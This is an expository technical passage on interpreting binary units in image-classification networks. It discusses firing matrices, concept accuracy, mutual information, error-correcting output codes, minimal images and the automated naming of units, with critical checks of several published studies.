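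Very few pairs came out near 0, which suggests that almost every unit carries some information about almost every class. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because with only 50 images in a class, the largest difference between the two distributions would average about 0.12 even if the class had no effect on the unit. A negative value means that the unit responds unusually weakly to the class, which can help identify the class just as a high response can. Negative classes are the extreme case of this in a binary layer.

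The measure is poorly suited to finding units that split the classes into two large groups. For a binary unit, it reduces to the firing rate for the class minus the firing rate for all other images. Suppose a unit has 400 positive classes, 600 negative ones and no ambiguous ones. Each positive class then scores about 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and each negative class about 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, rather than 1 and −1, because the other images always include classes of the same kind. A unit that separates the classes perfectly could therefore appear to separate them only partly, so the 2017 results don't settle whether ordinary networks contain units like those of Wu and colleagues.

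Park and colleagues made a more direct comparison on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet with a feature layer trained to be binary. They plotted a histogram of every unit's firing rate for the class "deer". These rates form one row of the firing matrix, whereas Wu and colleagues plotted columns. The rates cluster strongly near 0 and 1, with about half of the units in each cluster.

They then thresholded an ordinary WideResNet, choosing each threshold so that the proportions of zeros and ones matched those in the binary network. This matching makes the comparison fair, because a unit that fires for 99 per cent of all images will have a rate near 1 for almost any class. Unlike in the binary network, the rates for deer in the thresholded network do not cluster near 0 and 1, and the other nine classes show the same difference. Training for binary outputs, at least with Park and colleagues' method, therefore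 helps create the clean division instead of only revealing one that was already there. The histograms don't show how many rates are exactly 0 or 1, so they can't be used to count the positive and negative classes.

### Predicting a unit from the class label

Park and colleagues also summarised the whole table in one number, which they call *concept accuracy*. For each unit, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict from an image's true class label alone whether the unit fires. Concept accuracy is the share of correct predictions, averaged over all units.

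Since the label is the only input, the model can do no better than to predict, for each class, whichever state is more common. With equally many images per class, the best possible accuracy for unit j is therefore the average over classes of

max(P(c,j), 1 − P(c,j))

In the invented table, this gives 100 per cent for unit A, 91 per cent for unit B and 57 per cent for unit C. Park and colleagues' results, in per cent, were as follows:

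| How the feature layer became binary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| HTAF | 96.1 | 84.6 |
| Scaled sigmoid, β = 50 | 91.6 | 78.7 |
| Straight-through estimator | 89.7 | 76.1 |
| Thresholding at the median after training | 88.4 | 70.8 |
| Scaled sigmoid, β = 1,000 | 73.8 | 67.8 |

A unit trained with HTAF departs from its usual state for a class in 3.9 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. For a unit of the ordinary network, the figures are 11.6 and 29.2 per cent, so the class label still predicts its state far better than a coin toss would. Binary outputs alone don't make units consistent. The steepest scaled sigmoid produced almost entirely binary outputs but had the lowest concept accuracy, in a network that also classified images badly.

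Unlike the histograms, this comparison can give a high score to a unit that doesn't separate classes. A unit that fires for 90 per cent of all images, whatever their class, scores 90 per cent, and one that always fires scores 100. Thresholding at the median makes each unit fire for half of the images, so its lowest possible score is 50 per cent, while units trained with HTAF can fire for any proportion. This difference could explain some of HTAF's lead, but probably not all of it, because the clustering for deer persisted when Park and colleagues matched the proportions of zeros and ones.

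A high concept accuracy shows that a unit responds consistently within each class. The paper treats it as a sign that the unit encodes something meaningful for classification, which is not quite the same. A unit that fired for exactly the odd-numbered classes, as in the ten-unit code described earlier, would also score 100 per cent.

The remaining 15.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 limits how many cells of the firing matrix can be cleanly positive or negative. At most half the predictions in an ambiguous cell can be wrong, and none in a positive or negative one, so an average of 15.4 per cent requires at least 31 per cent of the cells to be ambiguous. The proportion is that low only if every ambiguous cell has a rate of exactly 0.5. If the rates were spread more evenly, it would be much higher, and if every cell had a rate of 0.154 or 0.846, no class would be positive or negative for any unit. On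 CIFAR-10, the same argument requires only 8 per cent of the cells to be ambiguous. The division into positive and negative classes is thus much less complete with a hundred classes than with ten broad ones. Park and colleagues did not test ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

Misclassified photographs may explain some of the departures, but probably not all of them. The network gets 20.5 per cent of CIFAR-100's test images wrong, and when it mistakes an oak for a maple, its units presumably resemble the pattern for maples. The patterns for two similar trees should agree in most units, but even if half of the units changed state in every misclassified image, this would account for only about 10 of the 15.4 points. Units therefore probably vary within a class even when the network's answer is right. This is possible because the readout adds up many units, so a few in an unusual state need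 not change the answer.

Ambiguous classes also make it harder to name what a unit stands for. Park and colleagues give a language model two lists of classes, one from images that make the unit fire and one from images that don't. A single image is enough to put a class on a list, so the same class can appear on both. They reduce this problem by using only images for which HTAF's output is close to 0 or 1, but nearly all outputs are, so this can exclude only a few images.

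### Entropy over the classes

A different summary asks how many classes a unit fires for. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, used it on networks that process sound, adapting a measure that other researchers had devised to find units specific to one language in large language models. They first rescale a unit's firing rates so that they add up to 1 over all classes:

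q(c,j) = P(c,j) / Σₖ P(k,j)

They then compute the *entropy* of these shares:

H(j) = −Σ_c q(c,j) · log q(c,j)

A unit that fires for only one class has an entropy of 0. If it fires equally often for k classes and never for the others, its entropy is log k, so low entropy means the unit fires for few classes. Kawamura and colleagues call such units "class-specific". Park and colleagues use the same term for units that are consistent within each class, regardless of how many classes make them fire.

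The two measures can rank units in opposite orders, as the invented table shows:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible concept accuracy | 100% | 91% | 57% |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| Entropy after swapping 0 and 1 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 1.78 |

Unit A divides the classes perfectly, but its entropy is higher than unit B's because it fires for four classes. Swapping its zeros and ones halves its entropy but doesn't change its concept accuracy. The entropy of a binary unit therefore depends partly on the arbitrary choice of which state to call firing.

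Entropy also doesn't measure how often a unit fires. A unit that fires for 2 per cent of the images of one class and for nothing else has an entropy of 0, just like a perfect detector of that class. Kawamura and colleagues therefore first discard the least active 5 per cent of units, then keep those with the lowest 1 or 2 per cent of entropy scores, and from these choose the units with the highest firing rates for particular classes.

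Kawamura and colleagues applied the procedure to two vision transformers that take in sound, each with 36,864 units across 12 layers. The units are not binary, so any positive output counts as firing. One network learned without labels, by predicting hidden parts of recordings, and the other learned from labelled sounds. Averaged over eight collections of speech, music and everyday noises, the first had class-specific units for nearly 100 per cent of the classes, and the second for 87 per cent. The procedure selects fixed percentages of the units, so it will always find some, and their number doesn't show that any of them separates the classes cleanly. The comparison between the networks is more informative and suggests that units can come to favour certain classes without class labels in training.

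The groupings did not always match the class names. When Kawamura and colleagues compared two collections of everyday sounds, the units for "train" in one collection overlapped more with the units for "wind" in the other than with its units for "train", probably because recordings of trains often contain wind noise.

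## What can a classifier built from one unit decide?

The firing matrix shows which classes always make a unit fire and which never do. Wu and colleagues point out that we can build a classifier from a single unit if it has classes of both kinds. This classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, but it is almost useless for identifying which class an image belongs to.

### Setting the weights by hand

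The classifier is a linear readout with one input. Wu and colleagues give each positive class a weight of 1, each negative class −1 and each ambiguous class 0. They also describe "first adding a bias 0.5", which doesn't work if we add it to every class. Let b be the unit's output and w(c) the weight of class c. The table gives the scores of a positive, an ambiguous and a negative class, in that order, for three versions of the rule.

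| score(c) | Unit fires (b = 1) | Unit is silent (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| w(c) · (b + 0.5) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| w(c) · b + 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| w(c) · (b − 0.5) | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Subtracting 0.5 from the unit's output makes the positive classes win when the unit fires and the negative classes win when it doesn't. Subtracting any amount between 0 and 1 would work, but 0.5 makes the two cases symmetrical. Adding 0.5 to the output would make the positive classes win in both cases, and adding 0.5 to every class's score would leave all classes tied when the unit doesn't fire. The slip doesn't affect the idea, and the original wording would be correct if it meant adding 0.5 only to the scores of the negative classes.

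An ambiguous class always scores 0, so the classifier never selects it and cannot output "neither group". For example, unit B in the invented firing matrix fires for 74 per cent of the teapots, so its classifier would put those with the dogs and the other 26 per cent with the goldfish and robins.

### One bit can name two classes

A unit has two states, and the classifier has one fixed answer for each. Suppose it answers with class a when unit j fires and with class z when the unit is silent. If there are K equally common classes, its accuracy is

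(P(a,j) + 1 − P(z,j)) / K

where P is the class firing rate. This is at most 2/K, or 0.2 per cent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which is twice the rate of random guessing.

In practice all the positive classes have the same score, so the classifier has to break a tie. Breaking it at random gives the same 0.2 per cent accuracy. For example, a unit might have 400 positive, 350 negative and 250 ambiguous classes. The classifier labels a photograph from a positive class correctly one time in 400, and such photographs make up 40 per cent of the collection, so they contribute 0.1 percentage points to the accuracy. The negative classes contribute another 0.1 and the ambiguous classes contribute nothing.

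Wu and colleagues write that these units carry "strong discriminative information for multi-class classification". That fairly describes the split between groups, where this unit makes no mistakes on 750 of the classes. But its output shows only that a photograph probably belongs to one of several hundred classes.

### How much information a unit carries

Accuracy is too crude to compare single units. A unit that fires for exactly half of the classes and a unit that fires only for whippets both reach 0.2 per cent, although the first narrows down the answer much more for a typical photograph. *Mutual information* captures this difference. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, use it to measure how much a unit's output helps to predict the class. For a binary unit and equally common classes, it is

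I(b;Y) = h(mean of P(c,j)) − mean of h(P(c,j))

where Y is the class label, both means run over the classes, and h is the binary entropy:

h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy is 0 bits for an output that never varies and 1 bit for one that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first term is our uncertainty about the unit's output before we know the class, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. Their difference is also how much knowing the output reduces our uncertainty about the class.

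In the invented firing matrix, the mutual information is 0.92 bits for unit A, 0.72 for unit B and 0.02 for unit C. Unit A has no ambiguous classes, but its mutual information is below 1 bit because it divides the six classes four to two. Mutual information is 0 for a unit that always fires, unlike concept accuracy, and it doesn't change if we swap the unit's zeros and ones, unlike the entropy over the classes.

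Now take the unit with 400 positive, 350 negative and 250 ambiguous classes again, and suppose that it fires for half the images of each ambiguous class. Its mean firing rate is

(400 × 1 + 350 × 0 + 250 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.525

and h(0.525) is about 0.998 bits. The positive and negative classes leave no uncertainty about the output, while each ambiguous class leaves 1 bit, so the second term is 0.25. The unit therefore carries about 0.75 bits about the class. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes log₂(1,000), or about 9.97 bits, so this unit supplies 7.5 per cent of what is needed.

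A perfect whippet detector carries far less information, about 0.011 bits, because it is off for 999 of the 1,000 classes, and being off rules out only whippets. Amjad and colleagues note that such a unit can still be useful for classification, and they propose a separate measure that gives it a high value.

A binary unit carries at most 1 bit, so a network needs at least ten of them to identify all 1,000 classes. Because n units can give at most 2ⁿ different answers, accuracy over 1,000 balanced classes is at most 2ⁿ/1,000. This limit is 51.2 per cent for nine units, so a network needs at least ten to match the 56.13 per cent that Wu and colleagues' binary network achieves on ImageNet.

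Units with ambiguous classes raise the minimum if their outputs vary independently of one another within each class, because n units then carry at most the sum of their individual information. At 0.75 bits each, the classifier would need at least fourteen units. Without that independence, only the minimum of ten is certain, because two units can be uninformative separately and informative together. For example, two units might each fire for half the photographs of whippets and half those of beagles, but always agree on whippets and always disagree on beagles. We would then need both outputs to tell the breeds apart.

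### Adding up single-unit classifiers

The simplest way to combine several single-unit classifiers is to add their scores:

score(c) = Σⱼ w(j,c) · (b(j) − 0.5)

Each unit adds half a point to a class if its output is the usual one for that class, subtracts half a point if it isn't, and adds nothing if the class is ambiguous for that unit. The classifier picks the class with the most points.

This is a known method of classification called *error-correcting output codes*, which dates from *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995). One makes a table of zeros and ones with a column for each yes-or-no question and a row for each class, called the class's *codeword*. One trains a separate two-way classifier for each column. To classify a new example, one collects the classifiers' answers and picks the class whose codeword differs from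 them in the fewest places. The number of differing places is the *Hamming distance*.

The method can tolerate some wrong answers. If every two codewords differ in at least d places, the nearest codeword is still the right one after up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. Dietterich and Bakiri give a 15-column code for the ten digits in which d is 7, so it corrects up to three errors. In a code with one column per class, d is only 2, so it can't correct any.

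Allwein, Schapire and Singer (2000), in *Reducing Multiclass to Binary*, extended the method by writing the entries as +1 and −1 and allowing a third value, 0, for classes whose answer to a question doesn't matter. In their simplest decoding rule, a wrong answer adds 1 to a class's distance and an entry of 0 adds ½. For n units this gives

distance(c) = n/2 − score(c)

where score(c) is the sum above. The class with the highest score is therefore always the class with the nearest codeword, so adding up the corrected single-unit classifiers is exactly the decoding rule of Allwein and colleagues. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues draw this connection, but it follows directly from the two formulas.

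The designer of an output code chooses the table before training. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes such a network, with a separate two-way classifier for each column of a fixed table. In the 2015 network, nobody chose the columns, and researchers read them off after training. A 0 in an output code means that the designer left that class's examples out of the training for that column, whereas a class is ambiguous for one of Wu and colleagues' units because the unit responds inconsistently to its images.

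Here is a small code for four classes, built with Dietterich and Bakiri's recipe:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beagle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goldfish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| School bus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any two rows differ in exactly four places, so the code can correct one error. Suppose a photograph shows a whippet in an odd pose and unit 5 wrongly outputs 0. The seven units then output 1111011, which differs from the codeword for "whippet" in one place, from "goldfish" and "school bus" in three, and from "beagle" in five. The scores are 2.5 for "whippet", 0.5 for "goldfish" and "school bus", and −1.5 for "beagle", so the classifier still chooses "whippet". Two units could give the four classes different codewords, but then any error would turn one class's codeword into another's.

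Unit 5 in this table fires for dogs and unit 7 for animals, while unit 2 fires for whippets and school buses, which have no obvious category in common. All three columns are equally good for correcting errors. Columns that people choose for their meaning tend to make poor codes. Dietterich and Bakiri compared codes on NETtalk, a task in which a program learns to pronounce English text. Decision trees got 66.7 per cent of letters right with a code made of meaningful columns and 74.3 per cent with an error-correcting code. Neural networks got 71.5 and 74.9 per cent. Dietterich and Bakiri explain that designers often add a meaningful column just to tell two classes apart, so those two codewords differ in only one place.

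They also shuffled the codewords of a 61-column code among the classes five times. Decision-tree accuracy stayed between 73.3 and 73.8 per cent, so it hardly mattered which classes a column grouped together. The test used pronunciation rather than images, but it shows that a unit can be useful to a classifier without matching any category people would recognise.

### Why networks use far more than ten units

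A minimum-length code works only if every unit is right every time. If ten units each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error on any photograph, all ten are right for only 60 per cent of photographs. Real units can be less reliable. On CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues' units depart from their usual state for a class in 15.4 per cent of cases. Seven units could give 100 classes different codewords, but with independent errors at that rate, all seven would be right for only 31 per cent of images. The actual network has many more units and classifies 79.5 per cent of images correctly.

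Extra units help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and a longer code can be less accurate than a short one if its units fail together. If each unit has a 5 per cent error rate and the errors are independent, the two-unit code for four classes gets 90 per cent of photographs right, and the seven-unit code at least 95. The seven units make 0.35 errors per photograph on average. If no photograph had more than one error, the code would correct them all. If errors always came in the most harmful pairs, up to 17.5 per cent of photographs could be misclassified, the limit Allwein and colleagues prove for this case. The two-unit code misclassifies at most 10 per cent, however its errors are grouped.

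For this reason, Dietterich and Bakiri require the columns of a code to differ from one another as well as the rows. Two columns with identical or opposite entries would produce nearly identical classifiers that make the same mistakes. Even with different columns, one would expect classifiers trained on the same data to fail on the same difficult examples. Dietterich and Bakiri observed that the errors were independent enough for the method to work, but left open the question of why.

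The 4,096 units of fc7 probably repeat much of one another's information. Amjad and colleagues reduced each unit's output to one bit in small fully connected networks and found that units in deeper layers generally carried more information about the class. The trend was clear for handwritten digits and weaker on CIFAR-10. Because a whole layer can't carry more information about the class than the layer before it, which is its only source, they conclude that units in deeper layers share more of their information with one another. This repetition protects against errors that affect only one unit, but it makes the number of units a poor guide to how many errors the layer can correct.

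Short codes may also require divisions that are hard to learn. A whippet and a greyhound look alike, yet at least one unit in a ten-unit code has to respond differently to them while also dividing about a thousand other classes as the code requires. Dietterich and Bakiri found that awkward divisions needed larger decision trees when recognising letters. The tree for one column of a 207-column code had 1,606 leaves on average, compared with 242 for a tree that recognised one letter.

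Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues (2021), in *LLC*, came much closer to the minimum by having the network learn the codewords. They added a layer of 20 units to a ResNet whose feature layer has 2,048 units. In the first phase, the network learned a 20-bit codeword for each ImageNet class, using the straight-through estimator to train through the binary step. All 1,000 codewords were different. In the second phase, they fixed the codewords and trained each of the 20 units to output the correct bit for each image, as in an error-correcting output code.

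The network reached 72.5 per cent accuracy after the first phase and 74.5 per cent after the second, compared with 77 per cent for the ordinary version. Twenty binary units, twice the minimum, are therefore enough to keep most of the accuracy. But these units take their input from 2,048 units with continuous outputs, so the result shows how compactly a network can encode its answer, not that 20 units could replace a whole feature layer.

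Twenty units have 1,048,576 possible patterns, and the classes use only 1,000 of them. Kusupati and colleagues treat an image as belonging to none of the classes if its pattern differs from every codeword in more than one place. At most 2 per cent of all patterns are close enough to a codeword to avoid this rejection. A code of ten units has almost no unused patterns, so it couldn't reject images in this way.

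Ordinary training does not push a network to use fewer units. AlexNet's designers fixed the width of fc7 at 4,096 units, and neither the classification error nor Wu and colleagues' reward for steep slopes favours using fewer of them.

### Hand-set weights and trained weights

In a trained network's linear readout, each unit that fires likewise adds its weight w(j,c) to the score of class c, but training chooses the weights. The hand-set rule is a special case, since

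w(c) · (b − 0.5) = w(c) · b − 0.5 · w(c)

which is a readout with weight w(c) and bias −0.5 · w(c). The only restriction is that the weights must be 1, 0 or −1.

This restriction discards useful information. For a unit that fires for 74 per cent of teapots, the hand-set weight is 0, although a firing unit is some evidence for a teapot. If the units' outputs were independent within each class, the best weight would be

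log(P(c,j) / (1 − P(c,j)))

with a matching bias of log(1 − P(c,j)) for each unit. This weight is 0 for a firing rate of 0.5, about 1.0 for a rate of 0.74 and about 4.6 for a rate of 0.99. The hand-set weight of 0 is thus right only for classes that make the unit fire half the time. At a rate of exactly 1 the best weight would be infinite, because a single silent unit would rule the class out. That would be reckless with rates estimated from 50 images, so a finite weight is sensible there.

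Training can also correct for duplicate units. If three units are copies of one another, the hand-set rule counts their shared mistake three times, so they can outvote two correct units. A trained readout can give each copy a third of the weight.

Park and colleagues score the importance of unit j for class c by the absolute value of its trained weight, |w(j,c)|. In a vision transformer trained on CUB-200, the five highest scores for Bewick's wren are 0.107, 0.094, 0.092, 0.088 and 0.084.

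Adding the same number to a unit's weights for all classes can make its importance score as large as we like without changing the network's probabilities, because it raises every class score equally when the unit fires. In the earlier three-unit example, the unit that does nothing to separate whippets from tabby cats would have an importance of 0.5 for both. Subtracting the unit's average weight over all classes from each weight before taking the absolute value would fix this. The score also doesn't account for how often the unit fires. A unit that fires for every image does only what the biases could do, however large its weights are.

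Park and colleagues use these five units to explain why the network misclassified one photograph of the wren. The units usually output 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1 for this bird, but for this photograph they output 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so four of the five changed. According to the importance scores, these changes could have lowered the wren's score by at most 0.36, which would cut its odds against a class whose score stayed the same by no more than 30 per cent. The changes may have had a larger effect by raising the wrong species' score, but Park and colleagues don't report the weights needed to check this. Unless the network was already close to undecided, though, many of the several hundred other units probably also contributed to the mistake.

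## What in an image makes such a unit fire or stay silent?

The firing matrix shows which classes make a unit fire, but not what in the photographs it responds to. A unit that fires for every picture of a whippet might respond to the dog's face, its short coat or the grass behind it. For two of the four units that Wu and colleagues plotted, the class names suggested no common category, so they examined the photographs. Park and colleagues instead gave the class names to a language model and asked it what separated the classes.

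### Cutting a photograph down

Wu and colleagues took their method from Zhou and colleagues' *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). The method divides a photograph into segments along its edges, regions and corners. It then removes the segments greedily, at each step taking out the one that seems to matter least to the unit, until the unit's output flips. The *minimal image* is the last set of segments that kept the output unchanged.

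Suppose a photograph of a whippet on a sofa is divided into four segments. The dog's face adds 2.0 to the unit's weighted sum, its body adds 0.8 and a window adds 0.1, while the sofa subtracts 0.3. With a bias of −1.0, the sum is 1.6 and the unit fires. Removing the sofa raises the sum to 1.9. Removing the window then lowers it to 1.8, and removing the body lowers it to 1.0. Removing the face too would leave only the bias of −1.0 and switch the unit off, so the minimal image is the face alone.

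A minimal image contains enough to keep the unit on, but it may leave out other things that contribute. For example, if the photograph showed two whippets, the method would remove one face and keep the other. The effects of segments also don't simply add up in a real network, so greedy removal can miss a smaller set that would also keep the unit on. The cut-up pictures look unlike any training photograph, and a unit may respond to the artificial edges around the gaps.

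Binary units suit this method because their output can change in only one way. With a ReLU unit, we would have to decide how far the output may fall before stopping the removal.

A unit's silence is harder to explain than its firing. Removing every segment turns any photograph into the same blank image, for which the unit has one fixed output. If that output is 0, the unit must flip at some point as segments are removed from a photograph that makes it fire. With a photograph that leaves it silent, the unit may never flip, in which case the minimal image is empty. The method can therefore guarantee a non-empty minimal image for only one of a unit's two states. Wu and colleagues show minimal images for both states, but they don't report how often the removal ended without a flip.

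### The seven units

Wu and colleagues picked one random image from each positive and each negative class of a unit and reduced it to its minimal image. They show results for seven fc7 units, with six positive and six negative classes each, or 84 images in all. Earlier visualisations looked for what images of one class share. Comparing classes is more informative here, because images of six whippets share almost every feature. A butterfly and a sailboat share few, so any feature they have in common is a good candidate for what the unit responds to.

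Some units match familiar things, such as dogs, animals and car wheels. Others seem to respond to simpler visual properties, which Wu and colleagues describe as repetitive patterns, square shapes and rugged textures. The minimal images for a unit they call "Wings" show the wings of butterflies and geese, but also parts of mushrooms, sailboats and mountains.

Since mushrooms and mountains have no wings, the name probably stands for an outline, perhaps a broad shape with sloping sides. The unit should fire for airliners if it responds to wings, and for mountain tents if it responds to sloping outlines. ImageNet has classes for both objects, so the firing matrix could help to decide which description is right. The example shows that a list of class names may look arbitrary even when the images have something in common.

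Wu and colleagues conclude that the firing or silence of a binary unit "usually" has a meaningful interpretation. Their figure shows seven units, only 0.17 per cent of the layer, and they don't explain how they chose them. If they had drawn the seven at random and could interpret them all, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 65 per cent of the layer was interpretable. If they picked the clearest cases, the figure shows only that interpretable units exist.

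Picking one image at random from each class prevents a biased choice within the class, but one image can't show whether the unit responds to the same thing in the class's other images. The unit might respond to a goose's wing in one photograph and to the water in the next. The six classes on each side are also only examples from what may be hundreds.

The descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence, because the people who wrote them had already seen the images and knew which ones made the unit fire. A viewer looking at a dozen fragments can often find something that half of them share. Wu and colleagues report no blind test, though one would have been easy to run. They could have given a stranger the description and twelve new minimal images in random order, and asked which six came from positive classes. With 924 ways to choose six images from twelve, a stranger would be very unlikely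 to get them all right by guessing.

### Parts that switch a unit off

The minimal images from negative classes are meant to show what keeps a unit silent. Wu and colleagues connect them with *negative parts*, an idea from Parizi and colleagues' *Automatic Discovery and Optimization of Parts for Image Classification* (2014). A negative part is a piece of an image that counts as evidence against a class. A dog's face, for example, is good evidence against the class "school bus".

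In the 2015 network, the same part can have opposite effects on different units. Dog faces make one unit fire and appear in the minimal images that keep another silent. Wu and colleagues say this "experimentally proves" that negative parts emerge in deep networks without anyone designing them.

We choose by convention which output of a binary unit to call firing, so a part that is negative for one unit would be positive for a unit with its zeros and ones swapped. The unit's output for a blank image would help to show whether the dog's face causes the silence. If the unit fires for a blank image, something in the photograph must have switched it off, and the face is a likely cause. If the unit is silent for a blank image, it doesn't need a face to stay silent, although the face might still cancel out something else in the picture. Negative parts are plausible in either case, because a network's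 weights can be negative, but the published images don't show which explanation is right.

### Asking a language model for a name

Describing units by eye is slow, so Park and colleagues automated it for a vision transformer with a binary feature layer, trained on the 200 bird species of CUB-200. For each unit, they gave a language model a list of the classes that make the unit fire and a list of those that leave it silent, and asked the language model to identify the attribute that distinguishes the two lists and briefly justify its answer.

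They applied this to the five units they had used to explain the misclassified photograph of Bewick's wren, a small brown bird that lives in dense undergrowth. The table shows the units' outputs for a typical wren and for that photograph, alongside the model's shortened descriptions.

| Unit | Fires for | Silent for | Usual output | Misclassified photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | Land birds of woodland and brush | Water birds, seabirds and aerial hunters | 1 | 1 |
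| 186 | Hooked or spear-like bills | Stout or conical bills | 1 | 0 |
| 690 | Birds of open grassland | Birds of dense shrubland or wetland | 0 | 1 |
| 153 | Bills that snatch exposed food | Bills that crush food or extract it | 0 | 1 |
| 217 | Plumage without yellow | Bright yellow plumage | 1 | 0 |

According to Park and colleagues, the misclassified bird appears to have a stout, conical bill and yellow plumage, and to be in open grassland. This description covers three of the four units that changed. It omits unit 153, which moved to the side of bills that snatch exposed food, even though a stout, conical bill should belong with bills that crush food.

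In the model's full answers, units 186 and 153 have nearly the same description. Both are supposed to fire for bills that catch moving prey and stay silent for bills that apply force, such as to crack seeds or dig into wood. If both descriptions were right, the units should usually agree. But for a typical Bewick's wren, one fires and the other stays silent, and for the misclassified wren the two are reversed. At least one description therefore leaves out something important about its unit.

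The explanations for the wren's usual outputs are also flexible enough to fit almost any result. Park and colleagues say unit 186 fires because the wren's slender bill suits it to catching small insects precisely. Unit 153 is also supposed to fire for precise catching, yet it stays silent. They attribute this silence to the wren's preference for dense, brushy habitats, although the unit's description concerns bills and feeding. The description also mentions bills that probe tight crevices, which might have fitted the wren better.

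The language model receives only names such as "Bewick's wren", not the photographs, so its answers rely on what it has learned about these birds, including facts that no photograph shows. A photograph of a perched bird rarely shows how it feeds, and habitat, when visible, is usually in the background. If unit 135 goes silent in response to open water, it will tend to be silent for ducks and gulls. "Aquatic birds" will then be a reasonable summary of its negative classes, even though the water causes the silence. Park and colleagues find that the model's answer for this unit agrees well with 20 selected photographs, but photographs of water birds would agree with both explanations.

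The model's answer for unit 217 includes CUB-200 as an example of a collection of such species. The model may therefore have identified the source of the names and used what people have written about the collection. The claim about yellow plumage is easy to check because CUB-200 has annotations for visible features such as colour. One could compare how often the unit is silent for birds with yellow plumage and for other birds.

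Park and colleagues report no control with random groups. If we divided the 200 species by coin tosses and asked the same question, a language model would probably still find a difference and justify it fluently, since the question presupposes that one exists. Comparing its answers for real and random groups would show how informative the real ones are. We could also hide 50 species from the model, then have someone use its description to predict which group each belongs to. If the hidden species divide evenly between the groups, someone guessing at random would get 33 or more right less than 2 per cent of the time.

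### Testing a name on new images

Other researchers have tested their descriptions on images they had not used to write them. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, studied a layer of 64 units in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways. For each unit, they collected the images that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum output and those that produced less than 20 per cent. A reasoning program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for one that matched the objects in the first group but not those in the second.

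They treated the result as a guess and searched Google Images for photographs that matched it. If at least 80 per cent of these activated the unit, they counted the label as confirmed, and 20 labels passed. They then tested those 20 on photographs they had held back, with results such as these:

| Label | Share of its own images that activate the unit | Share of other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
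| Mountain, bushes | 100% | 25.4% |
| Crosswalk | 91.5% | 28.9% |
| Central reservation | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Building | 81.0% | 73.4% |

The unit for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, responds to 97.5 per cent of pictures of one, but also to 85.4 per cent of other pictures. Its response therefore multiplies the odds that a picture shows a central reservation by only 1.14 (97.5/85.4), compared with 3.9 for the "mountain, bushes" unit. A description of a unit needs both rates, but the 80 per cent rule uses only the first. In a statistical test of whether a unit responds more strongly to its own images than to others, all 20 labels except "building" passed, including "central reservation".

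Dalal and colleagues say that an image activates a unit if it brings the output to at least 80 per cent of the unit's maximum, but this does not fit their own figures. The crosswalk unit has a maximum of 10.90. If the 91.5 per cent of crosswalk images said to activate it had all reached 80 per cent of that, or 8.72, the mean output for crosswalk images would have been at least 7.98, but the reported mean is 4.17. The percentages probably include every image that produces a positive output.

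A search engine can find only existing pictures, which may not match the label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates the test images instead. The method takes the 20 images that activate a unit most strongly, crops them to the region that matters most and groups the crops by similarity. A model that compares images with text then picks the best-fitting concepts for each group from a fixed list. Finally, an image generator draws new pictures of each concept, and the researchers measure how many of them activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of real images do.

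One unit of a small ResNet shows why the last step matters. Its strongest images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and either description might have satisfied a person looking at them. But only 26 per cent of the pictures generated for small round beards passed the threshold, compared with 98 per cent for curly dense coat, so Ji and colleagues rejected "small round beards".

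In a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet, the average share was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for the best earlier method tested. Part of this lead comes from discarding every concept that scores below the average and then averaging the rest, which automatically raises the result. Without this step, the share was 72.9 per cent, still the highest.

An image generator prompted for a curly coat will usually draw the animal too, so a unit that responds to poodles' faces could pass the test for coats. Testing with generated images also works less well when the network was trained on images unlike those the generator usually draws. The average share was 84.4 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes and 75.5 per cent for one trained on satellite images.

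To use the method on binary units, one would have to add a comparison between pictures of the concept and pictures of something else, as Dalal and colleagues did. Units in the 2015 network fire for 42 per cent of images on average, so a typical unit would fire for about 42 per cent of generated pictures whatever they showed.

### Labels that depend on the list

Another approach scores each label on a list by how well a unit separates images with that label from images without it. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, INVERT. Its score, the *AUC*, is the probability that a random image with the label produces a higher output than a random image without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit whose output is unrelated to the label scores 0.5. INVERT also tests whether a score differs from 0.5 by more than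 chance would explain.

Two images often produce the same output from a binary unit, and the usual convention counts each tie as half. If the unit fires for a share p of the images with the label and a share q of the others, the score is

AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2

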